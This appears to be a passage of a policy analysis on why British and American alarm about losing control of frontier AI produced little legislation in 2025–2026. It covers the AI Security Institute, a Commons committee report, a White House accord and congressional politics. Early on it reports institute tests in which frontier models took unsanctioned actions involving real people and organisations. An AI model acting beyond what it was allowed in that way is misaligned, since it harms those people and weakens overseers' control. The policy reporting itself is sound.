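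The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for AI, warned in Munich that same month about losing control of AI, so the new name did not mean ministers had stopped worrying about that risk.

The institute has also kept working on it. In September 2026 the American senator Ben Ray Luján cited its tests in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In October the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute would help develop ways to contain AI agents that attack computer systems. It is harder to tell whether the institute now does less on discrimination, as the MP Shockat Adam feared.

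Access to models has probably affected the institute's work more than its name has. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that the institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No British law entitles the institute to see a model, so it can't do its main job if an American company or president refuses.

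Labour had promised to regulate the most powerful models, but in November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model, make companies report incidents, or stop a release. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

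The committee argued that all this would help the economy grow. It calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but said businesses and the public would not adopt AI they didn't trust. Matt Clifford had also cited the prospect of growth in January 2025, when he argued for more investment. The committee covers business and trade and was addressing a government that cares about growth, so it may have chosen the argument ministers were most likely to accept.

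Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and it planned to amend its cyber security bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who said the plans included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government had said the danger must be taken seriously and had promised a law, but it still did not have one.

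### Washington after September 2026

#### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and the heads of Google and Meta. AP reports that the accord left room for future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, so a company that broke the accord would mainly risk its reputation and its relationship with the president.

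Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. In the announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump gave the group the task of making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high".

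The group has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play. It will also review how agencies learn about hacks and other AI failures, and recommend better responses under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its recommendations on incidents may therefore improve how agencies respond, but are unlikely to place new duties on AI companies.

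Trump's response fits his description of AI more closely than the responses in the other cases fit theirs. Before September he had said that heavy regulation could make the United States lose the race with China, and afterwards he chose voluntary audits and a group whose main task is to keep the country ahead. But AP reports that he also sees AI as a way to drive the stock market. A president who cared only about share prices would probably have done much the same, so we can't tell from his decisions how much the race influenced him. The alarm did seem to put incident reporting on his agenda.

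#### The proposed select committee

Several Democrats wanted Congress to create a committee that dealt only with AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for one on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, and Luján followed on 24 September. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". His committee would hold hearings, build expertise and recommend policy, but existing committees would keep their current work. Others wanted a joint committee with members from both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues for one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research.

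Senators' views of the danger did not predict their views of the proposed joint committee. Ted Cruz, who had called AI "scary stuff", said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the Senate's health committee, did not immediately endorse the idea, and Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the finance committee, wanted to see details first, according to WFTV. A senator who already leads a committee could lose some authority to a new one, however frightening AI is. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee, but Schumer hadn't said whether he did.

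#### What became law

By 4 December, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from February, shows dozens of AI bills but only one law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Congress had also put AI provisions into its annual defence act.

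In July, Lieu said he couldn't name any law with guardrails on AI that House Republican leaders had passed that term. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Republicans sponsored, is arguably one. He may not have counted it because it restricts what people publish, not how companies build AI.

### Why alarm produced so little law

#### The calendar

When ten House members asked for legislation in September, the House had only four working days left before the elections. Even bills with support from both parties moved slowly. Obernolte and Trahan's draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills got through the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

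The legislative calendar explains why Congress passed nothing in the few weeks after Coxon resigned, but not its record over the previous three years. In 2025, state legislatures, many of which meet for only part of the year, enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced, by CCIA's count.

#### Lobbying

The technology industry often lost when legislators had to vote. It lost the vote on the moratorium 99 to 1. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The industry has done better with President Trump, who ordered his officials to challenge state laws and has Huang as one of his AI advisers. But Trump may have agreed with companies before they lobbied him. It is also hard to see how much they influence bills that never reach a vote.

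The industry's opposition also doesn't explain why Congress failed to pass rules that large companies accept. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Companies could still delay such a law by insisting that it override state laws.

#### Party control

Party control explains a lot about 2025 and 2026, when Republicans, who had concentrated on innovation, led both chambers of Congress and Trump could veto anything they passed. It explains less about 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the presidency and also failed to pass a law on frontier models, although Republicans controlled the House. Britain is harder to explain this way, because Labour had a large majority in the Commons and held seven of the eleven seats on the committee that asked for an AI bill.

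American Democrats will test the explanation in 2027. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Trump will therefore have a large say in what becomes law.

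#### Disagreement about remedies

This explanation fits the widest range of evidence. State legislators in 2021 mostly agreed that AI's risks were serious but disagreed about formal rules. British ministers and the committee that criticised them both worried about losing control of AI, but only the committee wanted a new regulator. In Congress, members who had called for urgent action supported measures ranging from voluntary guidelines to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

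Disagreement over state laws makes agreement harder. Trahan and Obernolte both want to regulate frontier developers, but Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's floor by the end of November. Some state legislators would reject even a temporary ceiling. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year bar, and Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI".

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the framework the White House published in March. According to AP, the framework asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. AP's list doesn't include losing control of AI, the danger that alarmed Congress in September, so Democrats might most easily get Trump to sign a bill that doesn't address it.
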